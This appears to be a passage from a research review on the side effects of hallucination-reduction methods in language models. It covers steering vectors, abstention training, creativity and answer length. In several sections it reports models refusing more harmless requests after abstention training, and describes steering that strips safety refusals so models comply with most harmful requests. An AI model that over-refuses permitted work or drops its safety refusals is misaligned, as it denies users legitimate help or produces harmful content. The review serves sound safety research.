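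In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) note that Chen and Arditi recommend steering during training because it preserves accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Tang's team checked this by fine-tuning three models on data that teaches hallucination, with the steering vector at strengths from 0 to 3. MMLU accuracy varied by no more than 2.1 points in any series. However, at full strength the hallucination score was still 77.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, 94.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 70.0% for Qwen2.5-14B. Steering that leaves most of the unwanted behaviour in place might also be expected to have little effect on MMLU accuracy.

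Subtracting the vector from finished models pushed hallucination scores below 6%, but these were the original models, which had never trained on the bad data and started with far lower scores. Tang and colleagues didn't measure MMLU when steering these models, so their results can't show whether steering during or after training loses less ability for the same reduction in hallucination.

They also didn't test whether the hallucination vector changed flattery. The vector changed compliance with harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination.

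### Drift in other behaviour

Siu and colleagues built SteeringSafety to measure such changes systematically. The benchmark steers one behaviour at a time and tests the model on 18 sets of questions covering hallucination, bias, refusal, reasoning, flattery, morality and political views, among others. Two scores summarize the result. If $y_d$ is the original score on test $d$ and $y'_d$ the score after steering, then

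$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d \in P} \frac{y'_d - y_d}{1 - y_d}, \qquad \text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d \in O}(y'_d - y_d)^2},$$

where $P$ holds the tests of the steered behaviour and $O$ all the others. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. Entanglement is the typical size of the change elsewhere, whether for better or worse.

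For hallucination steering, the ratio of effectiveness (improvement in the hallucination score) to entanglement (change in the model's other behaviour) exceeded 1 in only two of 15 combinations of method and model. It was 1.76 for one method on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.20 for another on Qwen-2.5-7B. In the other 13, other behaviour typically changed by more than the hallucination score improved. Four of the five methods had negative ratios on Gemma-2-2B, meaning that steering made hallucination worse. Refusal was much easier to steer, with ratios of up to 9.68 for removing it.

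Hallucination steering also changed how often models agreed with left-leaning rather than right-leaning statements. The shift ranged from 25% rightward in one model to 28% leftward in another. Because the direction differs between models, the shift probably comes from how concepts happen to be arranged in each model rather than from a political slant in truthfulness itself. If so, a developer couldn't predict the shift without testing the model.

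Reasoning performance changed by less than 2% on average. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) likewise found that MMLU and TriviaQA accuracy typically changed by less than 5 points across several models, behaviours and steering strengths. General-knowledge tests are the usual check on steering, but they seem to be among the least likely to reveal a problem.

### Which losses depend on strength

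In Inference-Time Intervention, steering the model more strongly makes it answer "I have no comment" more often, so the combined score for truthful and informative replies rises at first and then falls. Strong steering can also make replies incoherent. When Tang and colleagues subtracted the hallucination vector from Llama at strength 3, coherence fell to 40%, although it stayed above 89% for the other models.

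Drift in other behaviour also tends to grow with steering strength. By default, SteeringSafety rejects any setting that changes the model's next-word predictions on ordinary requests by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. Dropping this limit made hallucination steering more effective but often more than doubled entanglement. At its chosen strength, Inference-Time Intervention had a KL divergence of 0.40 for LLaMA-7B and 1.41 for Vicuna. The two papers measured KL divergence on different text, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but both settings were probably well over SteeringSafety's limit.

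One remedy is to steer only where the model needs it. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested this on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B after instructing the models to hide their own mistakes. Honesty here means admitting a failure, which is different from getting facts right. For each piece of text, their method measures how far the activation lies along the honesty direction $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$, a number $\rho$. If $\rho$ falls below a boundary $m$, the method moves the activation to a target value $s$, and otherwise leaves it alone:

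$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,\hat{\mathbf{v}} \quad \text{if } \rho < m.$$

Selective steering and adding a fixed vector everywhere both restored much of the models' honesty. The fixed vector did the most harm to general ability and made the models repeat themselves in long conversations. Selective steering did less harm, but Llama still lost some ability when the researchers steered it towards honesty this way. They had used only settings that kept at least 90% of normal coherence, so fluent text doesn't guarantee that a model's abilities are intact.

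Other losses appear even at low strength. Goyal and Daumé chose the best strength for each method and model, and in four cases this was 0.5, the lowest they tried. Even at that strength, accuracy with an irrelevant passage fell by 11 to 24 points. Tang and colleagues found that most of the change in compliance with harmful requests occurred by strength 1.25, when the hallucination score was still above 96% in every model. Lowering the strength would therefore have removed most of the intended effect before it removed the change in compliance.

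## How changes to abstention affect the refusal of harmful requests

"I don't know" and "I won't" are both ways of declining, so a change aimed at one may alter the other. Making a model abstain less could also make it comply with harmful requests it used to refuse, while making it abstain more could lead it to refuse harmless ones. How likely these effects are depends partly on whether abstention and refusal rely on the same mechanisms inside the model.

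### Declining by default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which examines computations inside the company's Claude models, reports that Claude declines to speculate by default and answers a question only when something inhibits that default. For factual questions, internal features that respond to familiar names inhibit it. Claude can hallucinate when these features misfire, for instance when it recognizes a person's name but knows nothing else about them.

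On this account, a developer could reduce over-abstention either by making recognition more reliable or by weakening the default. Weakening the default would be riskier because it would also weaken any safety refusals that rely on it.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many components, only a few of which are active at once. They sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs into those the model knew at least two facts about and those it got entirely wrong, then looked for components active on only one group. One was active on unknown names such as the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film "20 Angry Men".

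Amplifying this component made Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Preventing the model from producing the component made it decline far less often. Amplifying the component for known names made it decline only slightly less often, though in one example it led the model to invent facts about a non-existent player. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

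The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma, but the components they found also controlled whether the chat model declined to answer. Fine-tuning therefore probably linked "I don't know" to an existing signal for unfamiliar names. The unknown-name component also suppressed the attention heads that retrieve facts about a name, so amplifying it may make the answer harder to recall as well as prompting the model to decline.

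Ferrando and colleagues counted only refusals that cited a lack of information. Their results help explain how models decline questions they can't answer, but leave open whether models use the same components to refuse harmful requests.

### Steering towards truth

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) tested whether making a model more truthful weakens its safety refusals. They applied Inference-Time Intervention and TruthX, the steering methods described earlier, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both methods raised the model's TruthfulQA score but also made it comply more often with harmful requests from the AdvBench and StrongReject test sets.

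The researchers then looked for a single direction with the same effect. They trained a very small add-on to give wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, which yielded a direction associated with hallucination. They then steered the model in the opposite direction. The table gives the results in per cent, from no steering to the strongest steering.

| Steering towards truth | TruthfulQA accuracy | Complied, AdvBench | Complied, StrongReject |
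|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Weakest | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Mild | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Medium | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| Strong | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| Strongest | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

Mild steering looks fairly safe, but it barely improved accuracy. The gain was 1.2 points, which would be fewer than ten questions on the full 817-question TruthfulQA, and the researchers tested on only a held-out part of it. The next strength up raised accuracy by another 4.6 points, but it also raised compliance with harmful requests by about 26 points on AdvBench and 38 on StrongReject. No steering strength in this experiment clearly improved accuracy without greatly reducing safety refusals.

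Strong steering might have broken the model. Accuracy rose at every step after the first, which would be unlikely if the model were producing nonsense. But its handling of other requests could still have degraded, and a lenient scorer can mistake a garbled reply for compliance. A better check is to steer the model equally strongly in a random direction and count incoherent replies separately, as Lim and colleagues later did in their experiments on abstention.

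### Attention heads with two jobs

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the trade-off to attention heads that contribute to both hallucination and refusal. To find the hallucination heads, they switched off one head $h$ at a time and computed

$$C_h = \big[\log P(\text{wrong}) - \log P_{-h}(\text{wrong})\big] - \big[\log P(\text{right}) - \log P_{-h}(\text{right})\big],$$

where $P$ is the probability the intact model gives an answer and $P_{-h}$ the probability without the head. A positive score means that the head favours the wrong answer. A similar comparison between refusals and harmful replies identified the refusal heads. The two groups overlapped considerably, and steering towards truth turned down both.

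When the researchers disabled heads from the overlap, the model complied with many more harmful requests. But they had chosen those heads partly for their role in supporting refusals, so disabling them should weaken refusals whether or not the heads also promote wrong answers. A more direct test would be to steer the model towards truth while holding these heads' outputs fixed, and check whether compliance still rose.

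It's also unclear whether abstention is what links the two. In the original tests of Inference-Time Intervention, steering made models answer "I have no comment" more often. If abstention and safety refusal relied on the same heads, we would expect a model steered this way to refuse more harmful requests, but Mahmoud's team found that it refused fewer.

The steering may instead make the model more willing to answer anything. In one of the paper's examples, the aligned model refuses a loaded question about race and crime, while a "truthful" reply lists crime rates for six groups and attributes them to the FBI. All six figures end in 44.6 or 44.9, which real statistics would almost never do. The model probably invented them, so in this case it became more forthcoming without becoming more truthful.

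The proposed remedy applies to fine-tuning, which can also weaken safety refusals even when the training data are harmless. Mahmoud and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to separate refusal features from hallucination features, then restrict the weight updates to leave the refusal features unchanged. They report that this preserved refusals and performance on commonsense reasoning without increasing hallucination. The remedy doesn't make the steering in the table safe. It also depends on a model continuing to refuse as long as training leaves the identified refusal features intact, which Lim's results give some reason to doubt.

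### Steering towards and away from abstention

Lim and colleagues built an abstention direction using only harmless questions. They compared answerable questions with three kinds that have no good answer: questions about a passage that lacks the needed facts, unsolvable maths problems, and questions with false premises. The three resulting directions were only partly aligned, with cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.57, so the researchers extracted their main shared component.

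They first steered Llama 3.1, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3 towards abstention on TriviaQA questions that the models had answered before steering and that had not been used to build the direction. The models abstained on 88% to 93% of these questions. Steering equally strongly in a random direction made them abstain on only 1% to 13%. The test included questions that the models had answered wrongly, so not all of these abstentions count as over-abstention.

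Many of the abstentions were premise denials. Gemma, like Llama, denied the true premise of the earlier question about Cleopatra. In 173 of its 300 replies to answerable questions from the three original sets, Qwen rejected the premise but still gave some kind of answer.

Steering also increased abstention on small talk, which requires no factual knowledge. On 50 conversational openers, the abstention rate rose from 8–14% to 64–90%. Llama normally gave a casual reply to "what's up?", but when steered it replied that there was no previous conversation or context. The direction therefore seems to carry a general tendency to withhold answers as well as a response to missing knowledge.

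That would help explain what happened when Lim and colleagues steered the other way. Averaged over the three original question sets, abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 100% to between 7% and 22%, depending on the model. Steering in a random direction lowered it only to between 58% and 82%. The models also began complying with harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of 100 AdvBench requests that received a harmful reply. The last column shows the results after the researchers removed the part of the abstention direction that overlaps with the direction for safety refusal.

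| Model | No steering | Random push | Away from abstention | Away from abstention, overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3 | 2 | 84 | 78 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 6 | 94 | 32 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0 | 6 | 93 | 55 |
| Gemma 2 | 0 | 0 | 76 | 31 |

The models sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests without giving harmful replies. Qwen 3.5 failed to refuse 72 of the 100 requests, but half of those 72 replies were harmless, often because the model answered an innocent version of the request.

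General damage to the models doesn't explain these results well, because random pushes of the same strength had little effect and the counts exclude garbled replies. But the researchers tried only one random direction per model, and a random direction mostly misses the features a model uses. A stricter control would push the model along a meaningful but unrelated direction, such as one for formality. If that also weakened refusals, the effect would have little to do with abstention. The experiment used a strength that made the models abstain on nearly every question when applied in the other direction. A developer who only wanted to correct some over-abstention would probably use a much weaker push, and in Mahmoud's experiment most of the harm appeared only above mild strengths.

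The last column tests whether geometric overlap explains the effect. If two directions have cosine similarity $c$, a push of length $\alpha$ along one moves the activation by $\alpha c$ along the other. In Llama 3.1, $c$ was 0.25, so a quarter of the push also acted against safety refusal. Removing that part barely helped. Removal helped much more in Gemma 3, where $c$ was 0.68, but $c$ doesn't reliably predict the benefit. Removal lowered the share of unrefused requests by 46 percentage points in Gemma 2, where $c$ was 0.30, but by only 12 points in Tulu 3 (built on the same base model as Llama 3.1), where $c$ was 0.32.

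### Why some studies find separate directions

*Two Refusals or One?* (Aaliyan, 2026) also used Llama 3.1 but seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The directions for abstention and safety refusal had an average cosine similarity of 0.049 across the model's layers, with a maximum of 0.183. When Aaliyan removed the safety direction, safety refusals fell from 98% to 16%, while abstention rose from 82% to 88%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The two behaviours therefore don't depend on the same dominant direction.

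This doesn't contradict Lim and colleagues, because the two experiments ran in opposite directions. Aaliyan weakened safety refusal and measured abstention, while Lim's team weakened abstention and measured safety refusal. Aaliyan's design could not say much about the second case, since removing the abstention direction had only a weak effect on abstention itself. (A probe could still separate the knowledge prompts perfectly, so the model does represent the difference.)

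Removing a direction is also gentler than steering against it. Removal sets the activation's component along that direction to zero, whereas steering can push it far past zero, into a range the model may never reach in normal use. A low cosine similarity between two directions doesn't guarantee that they are independent. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found several directions that control safety refusal and showed that changing one direction can affect another even when the two are perpendicular. This is possible because later layers can combine signals that were separate earlier.

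Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, tested whether abstaining for lack of knowledge and refusing harmful requests affect each other, mainly in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. They built pairs of prompts that shared a template and differed only in the part that should make the model decline. For example, they replaced a real novel in a question with an invented one. The knowledge and safety directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.19, but steering the model along either direction changed the behaviour associated with the other.

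In one example, a safety change caused a hallucination. When asked who played a nonexistent film character, the model first said it couldn't recall her. After the researchers pushed it away from safety refusal, it treated her as a main character in its written reasoning and named an invented actress. But the direction for ambiguous questions affected abstention on unknown names without affecting safety refusals, so the link doesn't extend to every kind of declining, at least in this model.

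Son and colleagues found much more overlap between the knowledge and safety directions. Each of their 213 sets contains four similar prompts: one about something fictional or unverifiable, one that is unsafe to answer, and a harmless, answerable version of each. In six models, the two directions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

The paper also reports that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto a common direction midway between the two. That isn't separate evidence of overlap, because the projection follows from the cosine:

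$$\text{projection} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}.$$

Even two perpendicular directions would have a projection of 0.71 on this measure.

The choice of prompts may also have raised the cosine. All the sets come from topics where refusals are common, such as personal data, fraud and weapons. A request for a fictional person's phone number may look like a privacy problem as well as a gap in knowledge. Son's team also kept only sets in which every model declined both problem prompts and answered both controls, so the directions partly reflect the act of declining, which is common to both.

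In a further test, a probe trained to recognize safety refusals identified knowledge-based ones with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge-based refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that a shared mechanism first produces the decision to refuse, and the model's final layers then determine the reason. The shared direction favoured words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separated words about availability from words about law and privacy.

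The table compares the four studies of how the two behaviours interact.

| Study | Cosine between the directions | Change to the model | Effect on the other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaliyan | 0.05 on average | Removed the safety direction | No clear change in abstention |
| Itai and colleagues | 0.19 | Pushed along either direction | Changed the other behaviour |
| Lim and colleagues | 0.25 to 0.68 | Pushed away from abstention | Most safety refusals disappeared |
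| Son and colleagues | 0.70 to 0.79 | Pushed towards either kind of declining | More declines of both kinds of harmless prompt |

Cosines from different studies aren't comparable because they depend on how closely the researchers matched their examples and where in the model they measured. The interventions had more consistent results, and Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) reproduced the pattern within a single study in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They derived directions from 11 kinds of declining, including safety refusals, incomplete requests and requests beyond a model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, but pushing along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests they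 should have declined for other reasons.

Most of these results would make sense if different reasons for declining had their own signals, all feeding a shared mechanism that produces the refusal. Removing one signal would leave the others working, as Aaliyan and Joad's team found. Strongly amplifying any one of them could activate the shared mechanism, as in the steering experiments. Joad's team found some direct support for this explanation in a core of components common to many kinds of refusal and other components specific to particular kinds.

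### Models trained to abstain

The steering experiments don't show what happens when a developer trains a model to abstain. A steering vector shifts the activations in the same way whatever the user asks. Training can teach a model to behave differently on different requests, so it might not affect safety refusals. But it might strengthen the mechanism that abstention and refusal share, if that is the easiest way to produce "I don't know".

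Son and colleagues provide some evidence, because they trained their own models before studying them. They used CRaFT, the refusal-aware tuning method that filters out conflicting examples, for abstention. They used FalseReject, which teaches a model to refuse unsafe requests but answer harmless ones that look similar, for safety. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests each model declined on XSTest, a test built around such look-alikes.

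| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.4 | 35.3 | 82.8 |
| Abstention only | 59.6 | 54.8 | 68.6 |
| Safety only | 12.4 | 20.4 | 79.6 |
| Safety, then abstention | 74.8 | 65.8 | 84.2 |
| Abstention, then safety | 15.2 | 18.2 | 32.4 |

Abstention training more than doubled the share of harmless requests that Llama declined, and raised Qwen's by about 20 points. The effect was larger after safety training. In Llama the share rose from 12.4% to 74.8%, so abstention training undid what the model had learned about answering harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones. Doing the abstention training first avoided most of the problem. Abstention training alone made Gemma, by contrast, decline fewer harmless requests, but the original Gemma was unusual in declining more of the harmless requests (82.8%) than of the unsafe ones (78%).

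These figures include every kind of refusal, so some of the new refusals may have been "I don't know" replies to harmless questions rather than safety refusals. In that case, abstention would have spread without affecting the model's judgement of harm. The comparison also has no control model, so it can't separate the effect of the "I don't know" examples from the effect of further fine-tuning.

Abstention training did not sharply reduce refusals of harmful requests. On XSTest's unsafe requests, refusals fell by 3 points in Llama and 4.5 in Qwen, and rose by 22 in Gemma. On AdvBench they rose by 10 to 13 points in all three models, but those figures are hard to trust because two teams got very different results for the original Llama. Son's team reports that it refused only 21% of AdvBench requests, while Mahmoud's team found that the same model complied with only 0.8%. The teams must have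 used different prompts or scoring rules.

Training experiments give some support only to the milder side effect, in which a model taught to say "I don't know" also declines harmless requests. Training a model to abstain less might have a more serious effect and weaken its safety refusals, as steering did in Lim's experiments. Son's models can't be used to test this, because their training pushed them towards abstention. Models rewarded only for right answers would be a better test, since they can stop abstaining entirely. Developers could give such a model harmful requests before and after training, and compare the change in its refusals with the change in a control model.

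## Effects on general ability, creativity and the detail of answers

People often ask chatbots for code, summaries, emails and stories, and "I don't know" is rarely a sensible reply to these requests. Methods for reducing hallucination may unintentionally change how a model handles them, because the model uses much of the same machinery for every task. In most experiments so far, general ability has changed very little. Creativity and the amount of detail in answers have changed more, in directions that depend on the method.

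### Helpfulness after honesty training

In an early test, *Alignment for Honesty* fine-tuned LLaMA2-Chat-13B on 8,000 trivia questions in two ways. One version learned to decline questions it couldn't answer and to begin its other answers with a phrase such as "I'm fairly confident that". The other was trained on ten sampled replies to each question, with the wrong ones changed to "I don't know".

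The original model and both tuned versions then answered 1,320 requests covering 55 kinds of task, including summarizing, coding and creative writing. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 10. The original averaged 8.62, and the tuned versions averaged 8.61 and 8.56. A smaller judging model, AUTO-J, gave 5.56, 5.54 and 5.52.

The average may hide a loss in coding. The score GPT-4 gave for code fell from 6.11 to about 5.70 in both tuned versions, while its scores for other groups of tasks changed by no more than 0.17. But AUTO-J's scores for code barely changed, and only 120 of the requests involved code, so the drop could be chance. The researchers didn't run a control model on these tasks either, so a real drop might have come from fine-tuning on trivia rather than from the "I don't know" examples.

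During training, every question came with an instruction that the model could decline if it didn't know the answer, but the researchers left this instruction out of the helpfulness test. If the models had learned to be cautious only when they saw it, the test would not have shown whether that caution spread to other tasks. A developer who keeps such an instruction in every prompt should repeat the test with it in place.

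Replies to harmful prompts hardly changed. GPT-4o rated 666 of the original model's 700 replies safe, 34 controversial and none unsafe. The tuned versions gave 38 and 31 controversial replies and no unsafe ones.

Accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, rose slightly, from 47.2% to 49.9% for both tuned versions. A control trained on the same trivia questions with their correct answers reached 49.3%, so most of the gain probably came from ordinary fine-tuning. The tuned versions rarely declined a multiple-choice question. But when the researchers added just 284 MMLU questions to the training data, the accuracy of the version trained on all ten replies fell to 33.7%. It declined 45% of the questions the original model had answered correctly, more than enough to explain the drop. A model's score on a general-knowledge test can therefore fall because it declines more questions, even if it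 has lost no knowledge.

### Training on invented terms

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, ran a much better controlled experiment. Their dataset, HypoTermInstruct, uses questions about things that don't exist, whereas refusal-aware tuning relies on questions the model got wrong. They collected 676 invented terms, checked that none appeared in three search engines or a large body of training text, and put each into questions alongside a real term. For example, one question is about how bad publicity affects a company "in the midst of an information cascade flux". The target reply is an explanation of publicity followed by a statement that the model has no information about the flux. The dataset also includes ordinary questions with ordinary answers.

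The researchers fine-tuned base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama3.1-8B and Gemma3-4B. (A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned one has also learned to follow requests.) They trained each version twice with each of 100 random training settings. The control run used 68,856 general instruction examples, and the other run replaced 13% of these with examples from HypoTermInstruct. The table gives the median difference between the two runs, in percentage points.

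| Model | Invented-term test | Accuracy of long answers | MMLU | Instructions followed | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −0.36 | −1.87 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.58 |
| Gemma, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | +0.54 | −2.29 |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | +0.30 | −0.46 |

The MMLU losses are tiny, and only two of the four are statistically significant. A loss of 0.3 points means one more wrong answer in about 330 questions, which no user would notice.

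Medians describe a typical run, but a developer usually releases a model from a single run. In the pair of runs with the largest MMLU difference, the instruction-tuned Gemma scored 32.2% with the invented terms and 48.2% without them. Some training settings are evidently much riskier than others, so a developer would need to test the finished model.

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel suggest that the MMLU losses occur because the new behaviour competes for space with other corrections made in the model's last layers. They trained only a small add-on to the model, and the new behaviour depends heavily on changes to those layers. In one law question, both models favoured calling an order constitutional until the final layer, where the control switched to "not constitutional" and the other model didn't. The researchers present this single example only as an illustration.

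Safety scores fell more than MMLU scores, but only the losses in the base models were significant. The researchers attribute the drop to models learning from the data to admit ignorance when they are unsure and to help fully when they are sure, as they usually are about harmful topics. A simpler possibility is that the invented terms replaced some general examples that happened to contain safety refusals. A control run that replaced the same 13% with other harmless questions would help decide between these explanations.

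An earlier abstract, *HypoTermInstruct*, covers 400 runs on the instruction-tuned models alone and reports negligible changes in safety. The loss in safety appeared when the researchers added the base models. Developers normally train base models for safety later, which might repair the loss, but the researchers didn't test this.

The training also didn't make the models give fewer substantive answers to ordinary questions, meaning those without invented terms. Explicit admissions of ignorance rose by 0.1 to 1.8 points on these questions, but replies that ignored the terms in the question fell by 1.7 to 5.2 points, so the share of substantive answers rose in all four models.

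### Three methods and two tests of creativity

Inventing things is a fault in an encyclopedia entry and a requirement in a short story. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected methods that reduce hallucination to reduce creativity as well. They tested three:

- Chain of Verification has the model draft an answer, write questions that check the draft, answer them, and then revise.
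- DoLa, the decoding method described earlier, favours words whose probability grows in the later layers.
- Retrieval-augmented generation adds documents to the prompt, in this case the three closest matches from a collection of coding tutorials, documentation and programs.

The first test, NeoCoder, has 199 programming problems, which get harder as the tester bans more techniques. The second, CS4, asks the model to revise a story to satisfy between 7 and 39 constraints. Both tests separate two kinds of creativity. Convergent creativity means solving the problem within the rules. Divergent creativity means producing something unusual. For programs, it is the share of techniques that don't appear in any of about 30 human solutions:

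$$\text{divergent score} = \frac{|T \setminus H|}{|T|},$$

where $T$ is the set of techniques in the model's program and $H$ the set in the human ones. For stories, it is a measure of how rarely the text repeats sequences of two, three or four words.

Convergent creativity hardly changed with any method. The table shows changes in divergent creativity as percentages of each model's original score. The researchers tested five models on programming (Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Qwen-Coder 7B) and three on stories.

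| Method | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up to +12.5% for Llama 1B, +2% to +4% for Llama 8B and Qwen, −3% to +2% for Mistral | +5% to +8% for the Llama models, about +2% for Mistral |
| DoLa | Mostly −0.5% to −2.5% | Down to −8% for Llama 1B, −2% to −3% for the others |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3%, with no consistent direction | Not tested |

Only DoLa behaved as the researchers expected. They suggest that Chain of Verification helps because checking a draft leads the model to consider other approaches, but they didn't test which step produces the gain.

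Most of these changes are too small to notice. If 20% of the techniques in a program are new, a 2.5% drop lowers that share to 19.5%, and the largest gain, 12.5%, raises it to only 22.5%. A careful reader might notice an 8% drop in a story's variety, but no human readers compared the stories.

The scores are also loose measures of creativity. The divergent score for programs doesn't require the program to work, so a failed attempt that uses an unusual technique raises it. The score for stories falls whenever the text repeats itself. DoLa sometimes repeats earlier sentences, which may explain some of the drop in its story score.

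The researchers offer a different explanation for DoLa's effect. They trained probes to predict from each layer's activity whether the model would write an unusual program, and the probes on early layers were the most accurate. DoLa works against early layers, so it may remove what makes the output unusual. When the researchers instead boosted the five most predictive layers and suppressed the five least predictive, divergent creativity rose in the Llama and Qwen models with no loss of convergent creativity. They didn't report whether the modified method still reduces hallucination.

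The lack of any effect from retrieval is hard to interpret because the retrieved pages may have been useless. NeoCoder's problems are embedded in short stories, while the document collection consists largely of technical tutorials. Useless pages would probably have had little effect on factual accuracy either. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that they never measured how relevant the pages were.

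### Whether creativity and hallucination share a cause

Creative output and factual errors could be correlated for many reasons. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) looked for a common cause by changing parts of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and measuring both behaviours.

They first disabled one small component at a time, either an attention head or a quarter of a feed-forward layer. To disable a component, they replaced its output with its average output:

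$$a_c(x) \leftarrow \bar a_c.$$

The component then contributes the same thing whatever the prompt is. They ranked components by how much removing each one lowered creativity scores on two story-writing tests, and kept the top ten in each model. They then disabled these one at a time while the model answered 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 2,000 from Natural Questions.

Disabling some of these components made the models answer more questions correctly. The gains were much larger than those from disabling 200 random components, so general disruption doesn't explain them. Answers stayed about the same length, and prediction error on ordinary text rose by less than 1%. The paper's charts show only those of the ten components that produced larger gains than the random ones, so the trade-off holds for some of the components that support creativity and perhaps not for others.

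The second experiment used steering. For each of 50 sets of three words, Glazer's team wrote one prompt asking for a creative story and another asking for a straightforward one. They used the average difference in the model's activity between the two kinds of prompt as a creativity direction. They measured creativity by "surprise", the average change in meaning from one sentence to the next. Other researchers have found that this measure matches experts' judgements of creativity fairly well.

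The strongest push away from creativity raised one model's TriviaQA accuracy from 50.2% to 54.2% and cut its surprise score from 0.051 to 0.039. In the other model, accuracy rose from 45.0% to 50.0% and surprise fell from 0.079 to 0.058. Each model gained four or five points of accuracy and lost about a quarter of its surprise score. Readers might well find such stories flatter, but no readers were asked.

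Pushing towards creativity had a worse trade-off. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell by 6.2 points in the first model and 11.2 in the second, while surprise rose by only 12% and 5%. Results at the intermediate settings were uneven. At one, the first model's surprise fell by 29% with no gain in accuracy.

Glazer and colleagues also built a hallucination direction from the difference between wrong and right trivia answers. Its cosine similarity with the creativity direction was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. As a control, they used a sentiment direction (positive versus negative), which should have little to do with either. Its cosines with the two directions were close to zero in Llama but −0.46 and −0.39 in Qwen. Such large values for a supposedly unrelated direction make Qwen's 0.74 less striking, and one control isn't enough to establish what cosines are normal between unrelated directions.

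Steering towards factual accuracy also lowered scores on two standard tests of divergent thinking, one on finding unusual uses for everyday objects and one on listing unrelated words. Of the four scores, Qwen's for unrelated words fell the most, from 68.1 to 60.7. The other three each fell by less than one point.

Disabling certain components changed both creativity and hallucination, so those components contribute to both. In this narrow sense, the experiment showed a common cause, which earlier comparisons of finished text couldn't do. It doesn't show that creativity causes hallucination, or that most hallucinations come from these components.

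The study also treats every wrong short answer as a hallucination, but some of the published corrections concern answers that missed the question. When asked when a film would come out in Canada, Llama began to describe the film, but with one component disabled it gave the date. A component that makes a model ramble would cause this kind of error without making it invent facts. Other corrections do look like factual improvements. When asked which opera singer was born Helen Mitchell, Llama named Emma Calvé, but with a component disabled it correctly named Nellie Melba.

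The two studies are reasonably consistent. Glazer and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination by targeting the shared components will also reduce creativity somewhat. A method like Chain of Verification need not have this effect, since it leaves the components alone and gives the model more text to work from. A developer can also switch off a decoding method or steering vector for creative requests, which isn't possible with a change trained into the weights.

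### Shorter answers with fewer errors

A long answer contains many separate claims, so a model can avoid errors without declining the whole question. It can leave out the claims it is unsure of or mark them as uncertain.

Suppose a model writes a biography with 20 claims, 80% of them correct. A more cautious version writes 10 claims, 95% of them correct. On average, the two biographies contain the following:

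| Answer | Right claims | Wrong claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 claims | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| 10 claims | 9.5 | 0.5 | 95% |

The cautious version scores much higher on accuracy and removes 3.5 of the 4 errors, but it also removes 6.5 of the 16 correct claims. If the shorter answer is the longer one with ten claims cut, 65% of the cut claims were correct. Cutting ten claims at random would have removed 8 correct claims and 2 wrong ones on average, so the model chose better than chance.

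Which answer is better depends on the cost of an error. If a wrong claim does $\lambda$ times as much harm as a right claim does good, the short answer wins when

$$9.5 - 0.5\lambda > 16 - 4\lambda, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \lambda > 1.86.$$

Someone checking a drug's side effects would probably prefer the short answer, but someone gathering leads for further research might not. A user would easily notice that an answer had halved in length but, without knowing which facts were missing, couldn't tell whether the model had left out guesses or useful information.

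Training for accuracy alone encourages a model to say less. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that many earlier attempts to raise factual precision, the share of claims that are correct, produced shorter and less detailed answers. If training also rewards detail, a model can fill its answer with true statements that have little to do with the question, so the reward has to cover relevance too.

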